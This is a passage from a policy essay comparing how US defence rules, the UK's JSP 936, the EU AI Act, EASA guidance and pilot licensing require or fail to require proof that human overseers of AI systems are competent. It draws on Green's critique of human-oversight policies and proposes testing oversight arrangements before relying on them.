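In June, US senator Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon what it would do to limit the risks if the new version shortened testing or reduced operators' ability to exercise judgement. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the definitions. The definitions matter here because labelling a system "autonomous" or "semi-autonomous" helps determine whether senior officials ever ask for evidence about its operators.

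Congress was considering its own changes. A Senate committee's draft of the next defence bill would put the review process into law, require systems to give their supervisors adequate monitoring data, and create a register of failures and near misses. It would also have the Pentagon study whether AI erodes essential military skills. The House committee's draft, as Liang describes it, leaves more to the Pentagon. But it would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The directive's 2023 text excludes systems that are not weapons, so software that only helps staff to build a target list can fall outside it, which looks like a serious omission after the strike on the school in Minab.

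Another provision already in law requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems by January 2028. Basumallik and colleagues list what the assessment framework must cover, which includes performance, documentation, testing and security but not operators' competence. The law defines a major system as one with at least 500 users a year, so an aid with 60 operators at a single base would not count.

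### The UK's JSP 936

The UK Ministry of Defence set its rules in Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (November 2024). The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, describes the publication's standard as "appropriate human oversight". Like "appropriate levels of human judgment", the phrase does not specify what would count as proof of competent use.

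JSP 936 is more specific about people. It calls for suitably qualified and experienced personnel, a term British defence organisations use for staff who are fit for a particular job. This requires competence, so attending a course should not be enough. "Suitably" also ties competence to the task, so ten years of watching a conventional radar screen would not by themselves qualify someone to catch an AI aid's mistakes.

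Nobody has experience with a new AI system, so an employer may rely on rank, years of service or a general AI course instead. None of these shows how a person responds when the system is wrong. A base could provide that experience in a simulator and record the results, but the phrase itself sets no pass mark or recheck date.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, excludes systems used only for military purposes, so it would not apply to the airbase. It covers many civilian uses. Its rules about people apply to providers, who develop AI systems or put them on the market, and to deployers, who use them in their work, such as a hospital that buys software to prioritise emergency patients.

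Article 4 of the EU AI Act requires providers and deployers of AI systems to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a sufficient level of AI literacy among staff and others who operate AI for them. They must take account of these people's knowledge and experience and of the setting in which the AI is used. According to the European Commission's published answers on Article 4, organisations need no certificate, can keep internal records of training, and do not have to measure what employees know. An organisation could therefore comply without finding out whether the people operating its AI can recognise a wrong output.

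Articles 14 and 26 apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias.

Naming automation bias helps designers see that a nominal human check may fail, but awareness is a weak safeguard. Skitka's students still followed 43% of wrong instructions after hearing the bias explained. A provider that warns about the bias in its manual has not shown that users will resist it.

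The Act requires providers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, including misuse that results from ordinary human behaviour, so they cannot simply write stricter instructions and blame the user. If such a rule had governed Tesla's Autopilot, regulators could have objected to a design that let drivers stop watching the road, regardless of what the manual said.

When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features, two competent people must generally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. Both reviewers may make the same error, as an operator and a machine can, because some pairs of faces look alike to everyone. If each reviewer accepts 30% of false matches and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both would accept 19.5% of false matches, compared with 9% if their errors were independent.

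Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", as well as support. The article lists competence separately from training, which implies that a course certificate is not enough. Overseers need authority because a nurse who spots a mistake, for example, cannot correct it without permission to overrule the software. But the article does not say how a deployer should prove competence or how often to check it. Overseers also do not have to be retested when a provider substantially modifies a high-risk system, although the system itself needs a new conformity assessment.

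Article 4 took effect on 2 February 2025. Under the original Act, Articles 14 and 26 would have applied from 2 August 2026 to the high-risk uses the Act lists, and a year later to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. In May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and member states provisionally agreed to move the dates to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. An employer using AI to screen applicants would then not have to show that its overseers are competent until December 2027.

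The Commission also proposed replacing Article 4's duty on organisations with a duty on governments and the Commission to encourage AI literacy. It left Article 26's requirement for competent overseers in place. Article 26 is the stronger protection because it concerns identifiable people doing a particular job. Guides from 2024 and 2025 describe the original Article 4 duty, so organisations planning their training should check the amended wording.

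### Aviation

The AI Act leaves most AI in aircraft to aviation law. In 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*. At Level 1, AI assists a person, for example by suggesting a route. At Level 2, AI works with people as a team and may carry out some decisions under supervision. In November 2025 EASA proposed more formal specifications for trustworthy AI, including a part on human factors, and invited comments.

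Under the concept paper, applicants for approval should give users explanations they can use in the time available, and design the system to reduce user errors. They should also identify new skills that users will need, assess whether the AI could cause existing skills to fade, and provide training where necessary. The Polish colonoscopy study suggests why it matters to assess skill loss. But a training needs analysis only predicts what people should learn, so someone has to test them afterwards to find out whether they learned it.

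Pilot licensing already requires pilots to demonstrate their competence. An airline pilot in Europe must pass a skill test with an examiner to fly a given type of aircraft, and normally a proficiency check every year to keep that rating. Airlines also check their pilots, usually every six months. The examiner can simulate an engine failure during take-off and watch how the crew responds. A pilot who fails cannot use a course certificate to keep flying. Because airline pilots work in pairs, these checks can also show how the two divide the work and whether one catches the other's mistakes.

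By comparison, a Tesla owner needs only an ordinary driving licence to supervise Autopilot, and no examiner stages a failure.

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes exposed a weakness in licensing. The pilots held licences, but their training had not covered MCAS. Regulators had judged the differences from the previous 737 to be small, so they accepted a short computer course for pilots moving to the MAX. A recheck tests operators only on the failures it includes, and somebody has to decide which changes are large enough to require more training.

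With AI, that decision has to be made more often. Suppose the airbase checked its crews every 26 weeks, as airlines often do, but installed a new version of its drone aid every six weeks. Even if each check came right after an update, crews would spend only six of every 26 weeks (23%) using the version they had been tested on. Checking everyone after every update would be expensive. It would be cheaper to recheck crews only when an update had changed the aid's pattern of mistakes.

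| Rule | Who needs training or competence | Required proof | Who checks | Does a software update trigger a recheck? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Operators and commanders | Certified training; for weapons under senior review, a demonstration that design and training allow proper judgement | Armed services; senior officials for some weapons | Yes for the weapon, but no express rule for operators |
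| JSP 936 | Personnel with AI responsibilities | Suitable qualifications and experience | Defence organisations | No fixed trigger in the requirement for qualified people |
| AI Act, Article 4 (original wording) | Staff and others operating AI for the organisation | Measures to ensure sufficient literacy | National authorities | No |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | People overseeing high-risk systems | A design that permits oversight; competent overseers with authority | Provider or outside assessor for the design; national authorities for its use | Yes for a substantially modified system, but not for overseers |
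| EASA's AI guidance | Users of AI in aviation | Suitable design, and an analysis of training needs and skill loss | Aviation authorities | Depends on the change |
| European airline pilot licensing | Pilots | Performance in front of an examiner | Authorised examiners | Depends on the change, but periodic checks continue regardless |

### Green's criticism

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies from various governments. Some restrict fully automated decisions. Others require that officials have discretion to overrule the algorithm, or that human involvement be "meaningful", for example by giving officials explanations and training. Green argues that these policies assume abilities people mostly lack. Officials often cannot tell good algorithmic advice from bad, and they may override the good and follow the bad.

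Green also objects that such policies make flawed systems acceptable. An agency can promise that an official will review each result, and so adopt an algorithm that is too inaccurate or unfair to use without review. If the review does not work, the public is harmed and falsely reassured, and the official may take the blame that belongs to the agency. This resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, but Green is criticising the rule that puts the official in that position.

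Experiments since 2022, including those Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, support much of the claim about ability, but the claim is too strong if it means human oversight cannot work. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, radiologists dismissed most of the AI's highest-risk warnings and still found more cancers. What people can do depends on the task and how the designers divide it.

That is a good argument for Green's remedy, which is to test the particular arrangement before relying on it. Green calls this institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and present evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review that justification, and the agency could adopt the system only with their approval.

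Suppose a welfare office wants software that flags possible fraud, and promises that caseworkers will catch its mistakes. Before buying it, the office gives caseworkers 200 old cases with known outcomes, including 40 that the software wrongly flagged. They overturn 12 of the 40, or 30%. If the decisions are independent, the true rate is probably between about 18% and 45%. The office could not then describe its caseworkers as a reliable safeguard. It could look for better software, redesign the review and test it again, or not use an algorithm. The AI Act requires many public bodies to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it, and to describe their oversight measures in that assessment, but a description would not reveal that caseworkers miss most of the mistakes.

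Defenders of present rules can argue that a general duty covers far more organisations than a trial could. A shop that uses AI to draft advertisements needs some idea of the tool's limits, but requiring a controlled experiment would be absurd. General duties also give regulators and courts something to enforce, and Article 14 puts part of the burden on designers. According to the Pentagon's test guidebooks, measures of human-machine teamwork are still immature, so a law that demanded conclusive proof might block useful systems. Refusing an AI system leaves the existing human decisions in place, and those may be worse and may never have been tested.

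This defence is persuasive for low-risk uses. It is much weaker when a regulator permits a risky system because a person will supervise it, since the permission then depends on a claim about how well that person performs. The cost need not be prohibitive either. A provider could run one trial with typical users, and each deployer could check whether its own staff, workload and software version differ enough to need another. The trial should include the comparison with existing decisions, as it did in Sweden.

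Green wrote about government algorithms, and public approval is harder to arrange for weapons whose weaknesses are secret. A congressional committee with access to classified results could stand in for the public. The Pentagon would have to send it the crews' test results before fielding the weapon, but the current law on waivers requires only a notice afterwards.
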